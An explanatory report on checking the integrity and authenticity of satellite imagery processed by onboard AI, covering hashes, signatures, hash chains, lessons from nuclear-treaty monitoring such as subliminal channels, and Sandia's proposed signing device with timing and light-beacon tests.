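# Verifying the integrity of data processed by AI systems in space and other remote sensing settings

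## What can happen to data between a remote sensor and its user?

Remote sensing means measuring something from a distance, usually with a camera, radar or radio receiver on a satellite or aircraft. Farmers, climate scientists and military planners use the results, but hardly any of them have access to the instrument. For decades, a typical satellite did little more than record a scene and transmit it, and people on the ground processed and analyzed the data. Part of that work now happens in orbit, where a trained model running on the satellite (onboard AI) may discard an image, shrink it, or reduce it to a list of ships before anyone on Earth sees it.

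Checking remote sensing data means establishing that it came from the instrument its seller names, that nobody altered it on the way, and that the stated software and model produced it. How much a check can establish depends on where it begins along the data's path.

### The path of one image

*On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data*, a 2022 design study by Crosby and Brenning from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides the life of a satellite image into stages. When a satellite photographs a harbour, for example, light from the ships and the water passes through its optics and lands on the focal plane array, a grid of light-sensitive cells. The array turns the light into numbers, which are called raw data until they are corrected, selected or interpreted. An onboard processor may correct or enhance the frame, then packages it for the radio downlink to a ground station.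 Ground software turns it into a data product, which is whatever the user receives, such as a corrected image, a map or a table of ship positions. The product is then distributed. Transmission and processing can take days in a conventional system, according to *Efficient onboard multi-task AI architecture based on self-supervised learning* (Inzerillo, Valsesia and Magli, 2024).

Different parties control different stages of the data's path. Whoever runs the harbour controls the scene, and can hide a small object under a cover. Several parties may be involved in the satellite itself. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) describes one such case in *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). The company Open Cosmos designed, built and operates CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite launched in March 2024. Another company, Ubotica, supplied the payload with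 its AI processor, and JPL wrote the algorithms for a test in 2025. Yet another party may own the ground station. The vendor usually handles ground processing, commonly with proprietary algorithms. The radar company Synspective wants to involve a further party by demonstrating AI processing of its data on partner satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites*.

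The user has no control over the data until the file arrives. Crosby and Brenning complain that each stage trusts the stages next to it without checking them. The usual safeguard is an error-correcting code, which catches accidental damage but does not stop someone who changes the data and recomputes the code.

### Decisions made in orbit

Clouds can block an optical satellite's view up to two-thirds of the time, so avoiding them is a common job for onboard software. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) report in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* that Japan's GOSAT-2 already steers its main spectrometer away from clouds in routine operation. JPL's test on CogniSAT-6 in July 2025 left more of the choice to software. The satellite tilted forward and photographed the ground some 500 km ahead, a model marked the clouds, planning software picked a clear target, and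 the satellite tilted back and took the picture. This took 60 to 90 seconds, with no human involved. Where the view ahead is cloudy, the software cancels the image, so no raw data of that scene exists.

Other models find objects. In *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026) ran a ship detector on CogniSAT-6 and compared two passes over the same port, days apart. On the second pass, the satellite transmitted only detections of ships with no match from the first. They tested this in orbit on three pairs of images and reduced gigabytes of imagery to bytes.

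In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) estimate what is lost when a satellite shrinks its data this way. They ran a detector on a development board on the ground and used its measured errors to estimate what a satellite would send from 68 commercial scenes of busy harbours and coasts. An average scene takes up 1.3 GB and contains 349 vessels. Sending only a 9-byte record for each detection cuts the data to about 4 kB, but the list misses 17% of the vessels and a quarter of its entries are false alarms. Nobody on the ground can correct either error, because no image comes with the list. Sending every image tile that contains a detection keeps 98% of the vessels and cuts the data to 29% of its original volume.

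A less drastic option is to vary the compression by content. Goudemant and colleagues also consider sending the parts of an image that show ships at full quality and heavily compressing the background, and Inzerillo and colleagues propose lowering the data rate over clouds. At the other extreme, the satellite sends only the model's output. In the wildfire example from *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues, 2026), a fire map needs 1 bit per pixel, compared with 208 for the original scene.

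The newest systems accept requests in ordinary language. In April 2026 the satellite YAM-9, built by Loft Orbital, used Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, to identify areas of interest. Human Progress' *A Satellite Just Learned to Find Things on Its Own* quotes a news report that calls this the first reported use of such a model in orbit.

When data is processed on the ground, an analyst who doubts a result can usually rerun the software on the stored input. In orbit, the input may be gone within minutes, and a second image will not show the same ships. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem that can arise when the scenes a model processes drift away from those in its training data. The model may score important images too low, so that the satellite delays or deletes them, or score trivial ones too high, so that they crowd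 the important ones out of the downlink. In both cases, operators on the ground lose the images that would have exposed the fault. The paper calls this a "self-blinding loop", and it can happen without an attacker.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Suppose an analyst buys an image described as Port Said, Egypt, on 26 February 2026.

If the file matches, bit for bit, the one the seller put into storage, it has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed it, by accident or on purpose, except in ways the seller declares. But if the seller stored a year-old picture under a new date, the image lacks authenticity, because it does not come from the stated source, time and place.

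An image can be authentic but lack provenance, a recorded history from capture through each processing step. For example, a picture may come from the satellite and date on its label, but if nobody recorded what happened to it afterwards, the analyst cannot tell whether software sharpened it or which version of which model drew the boxes around the ships.

Finally, a result can be wrong even when the record is complete and nobody has tampered with it. Castro Traba and colleagues encountered this at Port Said. Poor geolocation between two of their images led the software to miscalculate the area that both covered, and at first it produced no correct matches. They got usable results only after removing the step that relied on the overlap. The first output lacked accuracy, meaning agreement with what was really there.

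Churchyard's *Testbed-20*, an engineering report for the Open Geospatial Consortium, which sets standards for location data, defines integrity more broadly, to include accuracy, completeness and quality. That is reasonable for someone managing a data service, but a buyer who sees the words "integrity verified" may expect a correct map, when the usual mathematical check has shown only that the file has not changed.

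### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

That check uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. For example, the widely used hash function SHA-256 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string that begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning of the string to ef537f25. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A user who knows the original's hash can therefore check a copy by computing its hash and comparing the two.

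A hash alone does not identify the sender, and a forger who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature addresses both problems with two linked keys, a private key that the sender keeps secret and a public key that the sender gives to everyone. In RSA, the scheme used in Crosby and Brenning's prototype, signing is arithmetic with remainders, which small numbers can illustrate. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the image's hash is 4.

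- To sign, the satellite raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
- To check, the user raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4. It equals the hash of the image received, so the signature is valid.

If someone edits the image so that its hash becomes 5, the user's calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the edited version, a forger needs the private key. In this example, the forger could find it by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11, but real keys use a number of more than 1,200 digits to make such factoring impractical. A valid signature links an image to a key, and only indirectly to a satellite. The user still has to learn from a trustworthy source whose key it is, and a thief who copies the private key can sign anything.

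Signatures on individual images do not reveal that an image is missing. To detect this, Crosby and Brenning recommend a hash chain, in which each image carries the hash of the one before. Suppose a satellite takes images A, B, C and D. If C disappears, D still carries the hash of an image that nobody can produce. If a forger with a stolen key inserts a false C, two images carry the hash of B and the chain forks. A failed transmission also leaves a gap, so a gap is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering. Onboard AI complicates this, because a satellite that deletes cloudy images will leave frequent gaps. To distinguish these deletions from other missing images, the satellite would have to send a small chain record for each image it deletes.

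A Merkle tree lets a satellite commit to many files with one short value, and lets a user later check any one of those files alone. For four images, A, B, C and D, the satellite hashes each image to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the root, which it signs. A user who receives only image C, along with the hashes d and ab, can compute c from the image, then cd, then the root, and compare the result with the signed root.

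The saving grows with the number of files. An average scene in Goudemant and colleagues' study has 327 tiles, and a user would need at most nine extra hashes to check one of them. With the 48-byte hashes of Crosby and Brenning's prototype, those nine would total 432 bytes, compared with 4.7 MB for the tile itself. A satellite could send only the tiles with ships in them, and the user could check each one separately. The user would still have to trust that the other tiles contained no ships.

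### How data goes wrong

A signature protects data only after it is signed. The table covers the best case, in which a device signs each raw frame as it leaves the sensor.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does the signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A generated image takes the place of the real one | Yes, unless the forger has the private key |
| Editing | Someone paints out a ship after capture | Yes |
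| Replay | Last year's genuine image arrives as today's | Only if it also covers the time, or a hash chain fixes the order |
| False time or place | A genuine image carries the wrong coordinates | Only if it covers readings from a trustworthy clock and position sensor |
| Altered software | A modified detector leaves certain ships off its list | No; the list is new data, which the signature on the raw frame does not cover |
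| Hardware fault | Sensor cells die, or radiation flips a bit before signing | No |

Crosby and Brenning think a user must be able to trust six things about an image, including its time and place. They judge that intruders have an easier time on the ground, close to the user, than further upstream. In 2022 they wrote that an adversary could interfere with the spacecraft itself only through physical access or by changing the hardware or software during design and deployment, which they thought less likely.

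### The OPS-SAT exercise

In a public test for the space-security conference CYSAT in Paris in April 2023, the European Space Agency (ESA) let a team from the French technology group Thales try to take over OPS-SAT, a very small satellite in orbit that ESA used to test experimental software. Thales (2023) reports that its four researchers altered pictures from the satellite's camera, masked chosen geographic areas in them and hid their activity from ESA. ESA (2023) confirms that the team replaced an image and also turned the spacecraft away from its intended direction.

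ESA's account does not mention the masked areas or the concealment, and *Thales seizes control of satellite in cyber-security exercise*, Savage's report for the defence publisher Janes, relays the company's description. Both results therefore rest on Thales's word. ESA also knew in advance what would happen, supervised the tests and kept control throughout, so the exercise is poor evidence of whether an unwarned operator would have noticed. Afterwards ESA reset the satellite's memory, found no damage and closed the weakness.

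Even on the narrower account, an image can be false before it leaves the satellite. A signature added at the downlink or on the ground would have authenticated the replacement image. Only a signature made between the camera and the compromised software could have revealed the replacement.

It is less clear how far this applies to other satellites. ESA fairly points out that OPS-SAT was unique among its spacecraft in letting outside teams run software on board, and that the Thales researchers had inside information and an identical copy on the ground to practise on. But CogniSAT-6 and YAM-9 also run code from several suppliers, and Inzerillo and colleagues propose a design in which outside contractors write parts of the model and operators can update it in flight. Contractors are not anonymous experimenters, but Foulon and colleagues still use an onboard scheduler designed without assuming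 that the programs it runs are safe, and it gives each one its own small virtual machine. This isolation should limit what one bad program can do to the others. For a user on the ground to know which programs were running when the camera took a given image, the satellite would also have to send signed evidence of the software it had loaded, a technique known as remote attestation.

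## How do treaty monitors trust instruments on another state's territory?

Arms-control researchers faced much the same problem as today's satellite users long before satellites carried AI. Verifying a ban on nuclear tests requires seismometers near possible test sites, on the territory of the state being monitored. That state (the host) may want to falsify the readings, and the state that relies on them (the monitor) cannot post a guard beside every instrument. Sandia National Laboratories spent nearly two decades working out how both could trust one unattended device, and Gustavus Simmons, Sandia's head of cryptography, published much of the work.

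### What the host and the monitor each need

The instrument first needs physical protection. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes a design in which engineers fit the seismometer in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. The assembly is so solid that the seismometer would probably record any attempt to tamper with it. This makes it a tamper-indicating enclosure, which reveals interference even if it cannot prevent it. Inspectors also make random visits.

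The data loses that protection once it leaves the hole. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) therefore assumes the instrument is sound and considers only attacks on the data, such as forging it, changing it or resending old readings.

The monitor needs data that the host cannot forge. *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) explains the host's concern that a foreign seismometer might transmit intelligence along with seismic data. The host therefore wants to read everything the instrument sends.

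### Why a shared key fails

Encrypting an instrument's messages with a key it shares with the monitor helps the monitor detect forgeries, but it prevents the host from reading what is leaving its territory. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which each message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros. If the instrument encrypts all 64 bits, the monitor can decrypt the block and check for the zeros. A host that invents a block without knowing the key has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing those zeros.

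The monitor could reveal the key after each transmission, but any secret in the message would already have left the host's territory. If the monitor reveals the key beforehand, the host can read the message before it is sent but can also forge one, because the same key encrypts and decrypts.

Another option is to leave the readings in plain text and attach a short code computed from the readings and a shared key. In a poster on inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Mukhortova compares one such code, HMAC, with digital signatures. Anyone with the key can both check an HMAC and make one. The host, which lacks the key, cannot tell whether the code is genuine or a hidden message. The monitor has the key and could have forged the whole record, so it cannot use the code to convince a third country that the host broke the treaty.

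A pair of linked keys removes most of these difficulties. The instrument encrypts its readings with the private key, and the host receives the public key in advance. The host can hold each transmission, decrypt it and check that it contains the expected message before forwarding it, but cannot forge one. A digital signature gives the same protection while leaving the readings in plain text.

If an official holds the private key, Anderson notes, a state can disown an embarrassing record by saying that the official defected and forged it. The seismic system's designers therefore had the instrument generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

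One side could still have deliberately hidden something in the sealed box. Anderson mentions a remedy called "cut and choose", in which one side builds several devices and the other dismantles a sample. Suppose the builder rigs one of ten devices, and the other side takes apart nine at random and installs the last. The chance that the rigged device is installed is 1 in 10. If the builder rigs all ten, the other side will find the modification, provided they can recognize it.

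Simmons's 1988 paper links two or more authentication channels so that each party need trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can then forge a record undetected unless all the parties collude. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, which is fair for attacks on the data, but the scheme does not protect against a faulty or rigged sensor.

### The subliminal channel

When the host checks a signature, it assumes that a valid one cannot carry hidden data. Simmons discovered that this is wrong while studying a different plan. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. In Anderson's account, trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random. A Soviet sensor in each silo would sign a single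 bit, for "missile" or "no missile", and an American facility would pass it to Moscow. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify one silo among the thousand. If the sensors could hide those bits in their signatures, the Soviet Union could target only the full silos.

The mathematical weakness is real even though the historical details are uncertain. Schmeh (2018), in *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, reports a reader's objection that the SALT 2 treaty did not require cuts to Minuteman missiles, and suggests that Simmons may have confused them with another type. Schmeh also reports that the United States dropped the plan because of its cost.

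The simplest version hides one bit. The instrument secretly has two private keys, and the host's public key decrypts the output of both. Each message therefore has two valid encrypted forms. The instrument uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the transmission, finds the expected message and lets it through. The monitor encrypts that message with both keys to see which one the instrument used.

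Some signature schemes can hide much more information because they use a fresh random number each time, so one message can have many valid signatures. In his 1985 paper, Simmons replaced the random number with a secret message. As an example with small numbers, take a scheme by Taher ElGamal with public values 11 and 2, public key 8, and private key 3. Suppose the sensor in silo 9 is set up to report 1, for "missile", and secretly add its location.

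- An honest sensor would pick a random number, but this one uses 9. It raises 2 to the 9th power, which gives 512, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder, 6. That is the first half of the signature.
- It multiplies 6 by the private key, 3, to get 18. It then looks for a digit that, multiplied by 9 and added to 18, gives a total ending in 1, the open message. The answer is 7, because 18 + 63 = 81. That is the second half.
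- To check the signature, the host multiplies 8 to the 6th power by 6 to the 7th power and divides by 11. The remainder is 2. Raising 2 to the power of the message, 1, also gives 2, so the signature is valid.
- The monitor, who secretly knows the private key, also computes 18. It looks for a digit that, multiplied by 7 and added to 18, gives a total ending in 1. Only 9 works, so the missile is in silo 9.

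With numbers of realistic size, the host would find it as hard to detect the hidden message as to break the signature scheme.

This trick requires the monitor to know the private key, so it fails if the key never leaves the sealed instrument. Anderson describes another, using the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), that works without the monitor knowing the key. The instrument tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the silo's address, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. Anyone who knows which bits to read can then learn the address. Generating the key inside the instrument does not prevent this if the instrument's builder has programmed it to leak the address. By 1998, Simmons estimated that popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

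Anderson's remedy is to use a signature scheme that involves no random choice, such as RSA. In the earlier RSA example, an image with hash 4 could only have the signature 16, so the signer could not hide a message in it. A rigged instrument could still hide a message in the noisy final digits of a real sensor's readings, so the host still has reason to inspect the hardware.

### How test-ban stations sign data today

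The test-ban treaty has a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive traces. Its organization in Vienna, CTBTO, runs the network even though the treaty is not in force, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the treaty as not on track to enter into force. Once in force, the treaty would authorize inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event. Until then, these inspections can't be used to check the station data.

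Two Sandia papers from 1996 recommended much of the protection. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* favoured public-key methods for a treaty with many members, because with a shared key any member able to check a reading could also forge one. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* also called for signed commands to the stations, tamper protection for the sensors and short-term storage of data on site.

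At a seismic station, a device called a digitizer turns the sensor's signal into numbers. Guralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual* describes how the company's digitizer generates a key pair and keeps the private key in hardware, where nobody can retrieve it. The operator sends the public key to a certificate authority, which returns a signed certificate that others use to check the station's data. The equipment signs the data from each channel, then signs the whole frame, or packet, that contains the data. Frames in the current format also carry sequence numbers, which help the recipient notice missing frames. Stations that record very low-frequency sound also report whether the equipment vault's door is open and whether the clock is synchronized.

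These procedures are still in use. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course scheduled for April 2026, was to teach station operators to generate keys and install certificates on digitizers from three manufacturers. Member states nominate the participants, so the person who sets up a station's keys may be the host state's nominee. That person cannot copy a private key out of the hardware, but could generate a key pair on a laptop and submit its public key instead. The certificate authority cannot detect this from the public key alone, so it needs other evidence that the private key is inside the digitizer.

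The subliminal channel also remains possible. In 2019, CTBTO reported that it had added ECDSA, a relative of DSA, to its standard station software. ECDSA normally uses a fresh random number for each signature, and that number can carry hidden bits. The risk to a host is probably smaller than in the silo plan, because commercial firms build the digitizers rather than a rival state.

### Cameras, warheads and doubtful enclosures

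The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar problem inside nuclear plants. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the agency checks that they are not using it for weapons. Between inspectors' visits, it relies partly on surveillance cameras that sign their images inside tamper-indicating housings. Where software helps pick out suspicious frames, an inspector who doubts its selection can check the signed footage.

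Monitoring nuclear warheads is more delicate because the measurements may reveal secrets. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a device called the Red Box, which checks that data came from authentic monitoring equipment, signs it and sends it to the host. The host reviews the data and then forwards it to the monitor. Because the data is signed before the host receives it, the host can't alter it unnoticed.

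All these systems depend on the enclosure. Someone who opens it undetected could feed the instrument a false signal, and the signatures would still be valid. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* calls its sensor enclosures for inactive chemical weapons sites "tamper-proof", but such labels deserve caution. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, a paper by vulnerability assessors, says they often find measures that only look secure, including in international nuclear safeguards. It adds that a convincing appearance may deter an attacker for a while. But appearance does not help a monitor determine whether a particular reading is genuine.

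### What changes in orbit

A treaty network's raw data is small enough to send to analysts on the ground. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, more than 30 GB a day passes between the stations, the data centre and the member states on average. The same volume would hold only about 23 satellite scenes of the average size in Goudemant and colleagues' study. If a satellite therefore sends only a list of ships, a monitor does not have the same chance to re-examine the data.

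Inspectors cannot visit a satellite after launch to check a seal or replace a suspect part, so the two sides have to dismantle sample units, seal the instrument and generate its keys beforehand. Launch puts the hardware out of reach of most physical tampering, an advantage over an instrument buried on the host's territory. The software can still be tampered with, because operators can send a satellite new code for years.

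A satellite's operator may also be the party under suspicion. At a test-ban station, the host, the digitizer's manufacturer and the data centre are usually separate parties, but a satellite company may choose its own suppliers, command the spacecraft, update the software and receive the data before any customer does. Simmons's approach would require the customer, or someone the customer trusts, to supply a signing device before launch. Like the host of a monitoring station, the operator would then have another party's sealed device on board and good reason to ask what other information its signatures might contain.

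## How can a satellite sign an image at the moment of capture?

A signing device on another party's satellite is a more demanding version of the authenticated camera, which signs each picture before its owner can alter it. NASA's *Digital camera with apparatus for authentication of images* describes a simple design in which the camera's processor signs each image file with a private key unique to that camera, and the housing carries the matching public key. Leica, Sony and Nikon have developed similar signing for their cameras, according to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*.

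Such a signature links a picture to a camera, but the owner can still set the camera's clock to the wrong date. *An Authenticated Camera* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 1996) describes protocols that also establish the time and place. The camera must contact a base station before and after it takes a series of pictures. The first contact can supply an unpredictable random number, and if the camera includes that number in what it signs, the pictures cannot be older than the number. The second contact sets the latest time the camera could have taken them. *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (Bennett, 2003) describes related techniques that make a recording hard to misdate, even for the people who built and operated the equipment.

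A satellite's contacts with a trusted station can be too far apart to show usefully when it took an image. At an altitude of 550 km, a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes. If it contacts the station once per orbit, the user learns only that it took the image somewhere along a full orbit. The signing device therefore needs its own reliable clock.

### Six requirements

Crosby and Brenning build on the 1996 work to define six requirements for trusting a satellite image.

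| Requirement | What must be true | How an image could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The stated capture time is correct | An old picture carries today's date |
| Location | The sensor was where the record places it | The "satellite" camera is in a laboratory |
| Orientation | The sensor pointed in the stated direction | The satellite photographed the next port along the coast |
| View | The sensor had a real, unobstructed view | Someone fed a generated scene into the electronics |
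| Origin | The named instrument took the image | A second device signs with a copied key |
| Content | Nobody made unauthorized changes to the image or its metadata | Someone painted out a ship |

A signature can verify an image's origin and content, provided the key stays secret. The view is harder to guarantee, because a camera pointed at a good print of a harbour will sign its image of the print. Crosby and Brenning's definition also rules out staged scenes, such as a harbour full of decoy ships, but none of their checks would detect one.

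### A sealed device beside the sensor

One proposed solution is a separate piece of hardware that acts like a notary public who watches a client take a photograph and then certifies it. An organization that both the satellite operator and the user trust, such as an independent standards laboratory, would build the device, install its keys and monitor it.

In an ordinary satellite, the onboard computer reads each frame from the sensor. In the Sandia design, the signing device does this instead.

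- It reads the raw frame directly from the focal plane array.
- It adds the time from its own clock, readings from its own motion sensor and the hash of the previous image.
- It hashes the image and this metadata with SHA-3-384, which produces a 48-byte hash, and signs the hash with RSA-4096, which produces a 512-byte signature.
- It passes the image and signature to the satellite's computer for transmission.

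Once an image is signed at capture, it can still be lost in the computer, the radio link or the ground station, but any alteration there can be detected. Such a signature would have exposed the replaced image in the OPS-SAT exercise. The Thales team also turned the spacecraft during the exercise, and a motion sensor outside the team's control could have recorded the turn.

That sensor is an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. On a laboratory bench, it registers the bench pushing up against gravity. In orbit, it registers almost no acceleration because the satellite and everything in it fall together. This is good evidence that the device is in space, but the reading is much the same in every orbit and the unit cannot supply coordinates, so evidence of location has to come from tests after launch. Clock errors also affect location. A user who works out the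 position of a satellite at 550 km from its published orbit and the signed time will be off by about 7.6 km for each second of clock error, because the satellite travels that far in a second.

The private key needs protection from anyone who gets hold of the device. Crosby and Brenning recommend a chip with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. In one common type, thousands of memory cells each settle to 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Most cells settle the same way every time, but the pattern differs from chip to chip. The chip turns its pattern into a key and uses it to decrypt the stored private key. A thief who copies the memory gets only an encrypted private key, and another chip of the same model cannot decrypt it.

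The patent application that Sandia National Laboratories filed in April 2021, *Systems and methods for verification and authentication of remote sensing imagery*, also covers a tamper-evident container. The container can block unauthorized electrical connections between the signing device and the rest of the satellite.

### Inspections before launch

Crosby and Brenning concede that someone with enough time and access can defeat these protections. The people assembling the satellite may have both, so the design relies on seven precautions taken before launch.

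The trusted organization makes the signing device in its own secure facility and gives the satellite's builders test units, so they can design around the device without handling the real one. Once the real one arrives, the organization limits how long the builders have it unsupervised. Inspectors check for tampering at each important stage of assembly, especially before other parts hide the device, and apply seals where useful. They also review the satellite's design and look inside the satellite to make sure nothing sits between the sensor and the signing device and nobody can reroute that connection after launch.

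The organization installs the keys as close to launch as possible, so that a device stolen earlier contains no keys. Finally, it collects all the test units and spares and checks them too, because a builder who had opened one might have learned how to open the device that flew.

Whoever prepares a key for installation on the satellite could keep a copy. The sealed seismometers avoided this weakness by generating their own keys. If the satellite's signing device did the same and released only the public half, the user would not have to rely on the organization to destroy its copy.

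### Checking each image as it arrives

After launch, Crosby and Brenning require three kinds of check. The simplest applies to every image. The user verifies the signature, checks that the image has a later time than the previous image and contains that image's hash, and compares the motion sensor's reading with the camera angle reported elsewhere in the file.

A fork in this chain can reveal a stolen key even when every signature is valid. A user who buys only one image would not notice the fork, so somebody has to collect the records for the whole chain.

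### Timing a reply from orbit

A dishonest operator could keep the signing device in a laboratory on the ground and feed it pictures, and the images would still pass as valid. To check for this, the challenge-and-response test has a trusted ground station send the satellite a random number. The signing device combines the number with the time, the motion sensor's reading and any record of tampering, encrypts the package with its private key and returns it. The random number prevents the operator from recording a reply in advance, and the time in the reply must fall between when the station sent the number and when it received the answer.

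The station also measures how long the reply takes. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, so a round trip to a satellite 550 km directly overhead takes at least 3.7 milliseconds (ms). If the satellite secretly forwards the request to a device on another satellite 1,000 km away, the extra 2,000 km delays the reply by 6.7 ms. Forwarding it to a device on the ground directly below adds only 3.7 ms.

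Signing takes time as well, and the test works only if the station knows how much. Suppose signing takes 50 ms on average.

- If it always takes between 49.5 and 50.5 ms, honest replies arrive after 53.2 to 54.2 ms. A reply relayed through the second satellite takes at least 59.8 ms, so the station can detect the relay.
- If it takes anywhere from 45 to 55 ms, honest replies arrive after 48.7 to 58.7 ms. A relayed reply can arrive after 55.3 ms, which looks normal.

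For every millisecond of uncertainty in the signal's round-trip time, the satellite could relay the signal to a device 150 km away without being detected. The uncertainty includes any delay in the satellite's radio and computer, which belong to the operator. The station must also know how far away the satellite is. When the satellite is near the horizon, it is about 2,700 km away, and the round trip takes 18 ms even without a relay.

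Crosby and Brenning say the test confirms that the private key is in orbit, but that claim is too strong if somebody has a copy of the key. A fast computer on the ground might sign in 5 ms instead of 50. In the 45 ms saved, a signal could travel from the satellite to a computer 6,700 km away and back. The test can locate the signing device only if the station knows how fast it signs, so the test depends on the inspections that keep the key inside that device. A better protocol would time an exchange of random bits, which takes almost no computing, and have the device sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

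According to the paper, an untrusted ground station could also pass the request to a hidden device on the ground. Even with a trusted station, a hidden receiver close to its antenna could pick up the random number, sign it and send the answer up for the satellite to return. The signal would travel the same distance as a genuine reply, so the timing would look right. Testing from unannounced places would make this harder, and measurements from several stations at once can narrow down the position of whatever is replying.

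### A light that must appear in the picture

The challenge-and-response test involves no image, so a satellite could pass it with its lens covered or with a generated scene fed to its sensor. Crosby and Brenning's paper nevertheless lists "view" among the requirements the test checks. Their later conference slides drop "view" from the list, which seems right.

One proposal for checking what the satellite was looking at is to aim a light at it from the ground while it takes a picture. The light's operators choose its colour, brightness or position at random and record the choice. When the signed image arrives, they look for the light and compare it with their record. If it matches, the sensor was looking at that piece of ground from the expected place and in the expected direction.

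Suppose each lamp can show one of four colours at one of four brightness levels. That gives 16 combinations, so someone inventing a scene has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing one lamp's setting. With five lamps in view, the chance of guessing them all falls to about 1 in a million. If the lamps change every second, a picture from a few seconds earlier will also fail.

A forger might see the lamps with another satellite and add them to a false scene. Crosby and Brenning therefore recommend a narrow beam that follows the satellite on a motorized mount. A beam that widens by 1 metre for every kilometre it travels would be about 550 metres across at this satellite. The operator also should not know about the test in advance. The testers can use a published imaging schedule or order a picture through an account that does not identify them.

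The test can fail even if no one has tampered with the image. The clocks may disagree, the light may have missed the satellite, or the software may have placed the image slightly off on the map. Clouds would also hide the light, and onboard AI that discards cloudy pictures would delete the test image. A satellite that normally sends only a list of ships cannot be tested this way unless it also sends the picture.

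A passed test is evidence only about the picture tested. Someone able to switch between the real sensor and a false source could use the real one whenever a test seemed likely. Unannounced tests make switching risky, and the inspection before launch is supposed to make it impossible.

### Limits of the design and the planned flight

Crosby and Brenning acknowledge three weaknesses. First, anyone who can reach the satellite in orbit, or remotely change the connection between the sensor and the signing device, can defeat the protection of the view. Second, the operator can prevent a precise check of the clock by refusing to relay test messages promptly. The user can then confirm only that the times on successive images never go backwards, so a clock that is consistently an hour slow would pass. Third, even routine processing invalidates the signature, so the device or the user has to do the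 processing.

Evidence that the system works is limited. The 2022 slides show a laboratory test of the whole sequence, with a signal generator in place of the light on the ground. Software extracted the signal from the signed image. According to the paper, a prototype was to fly to the International Space Station in early 2023.

That date slipped. In August 2023, Sandia Lab News (2023) listed Crosby's "integrity box" among the technologies on a payload called ASTRID. Sandia National Laboratories' *Testing new technology and research on orbit* says ASTRID was due to launch after LEONIDAS, a payload astronauts had just installed on the station. Sandia does not appear to have published any results from the integrity box in orbit since then. The design's most difficult claims, about timing a reply through a working satellite and finding a light from the ground in a real image, therefore still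 lack public evidence from space.

### How long a signature lasts

A satellite can operate for more than a decade, and people may use its images long after that. A researcher in 2040 who wants to know whether a forest was standing in 2027 needs a signature that nobody has learned to forge. Anyone who breaks the signature scheme in 2035 can produce a false image dated 2027 with a valid signature.

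RSA is safe only while factoring very large numbers remains impractical, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could factor them. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, reports that the US standards body NIST plans to discourage the use of 2048-bit RSA keys from 2030 and disallow them from 2035. The 4096-bit keys in the Sandia prototype would be harder for a quantum computer to break, but not hard enough to offer lasting protection.

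Progress in attacking RSA keys with ordinary computers sped up in 2026. In September, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in November, AI agents from Google DeepMind reduced the cost of forging signatures made with 1024-bit keys. Both that article and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) judged that 2048-bit keys were still out of reach.

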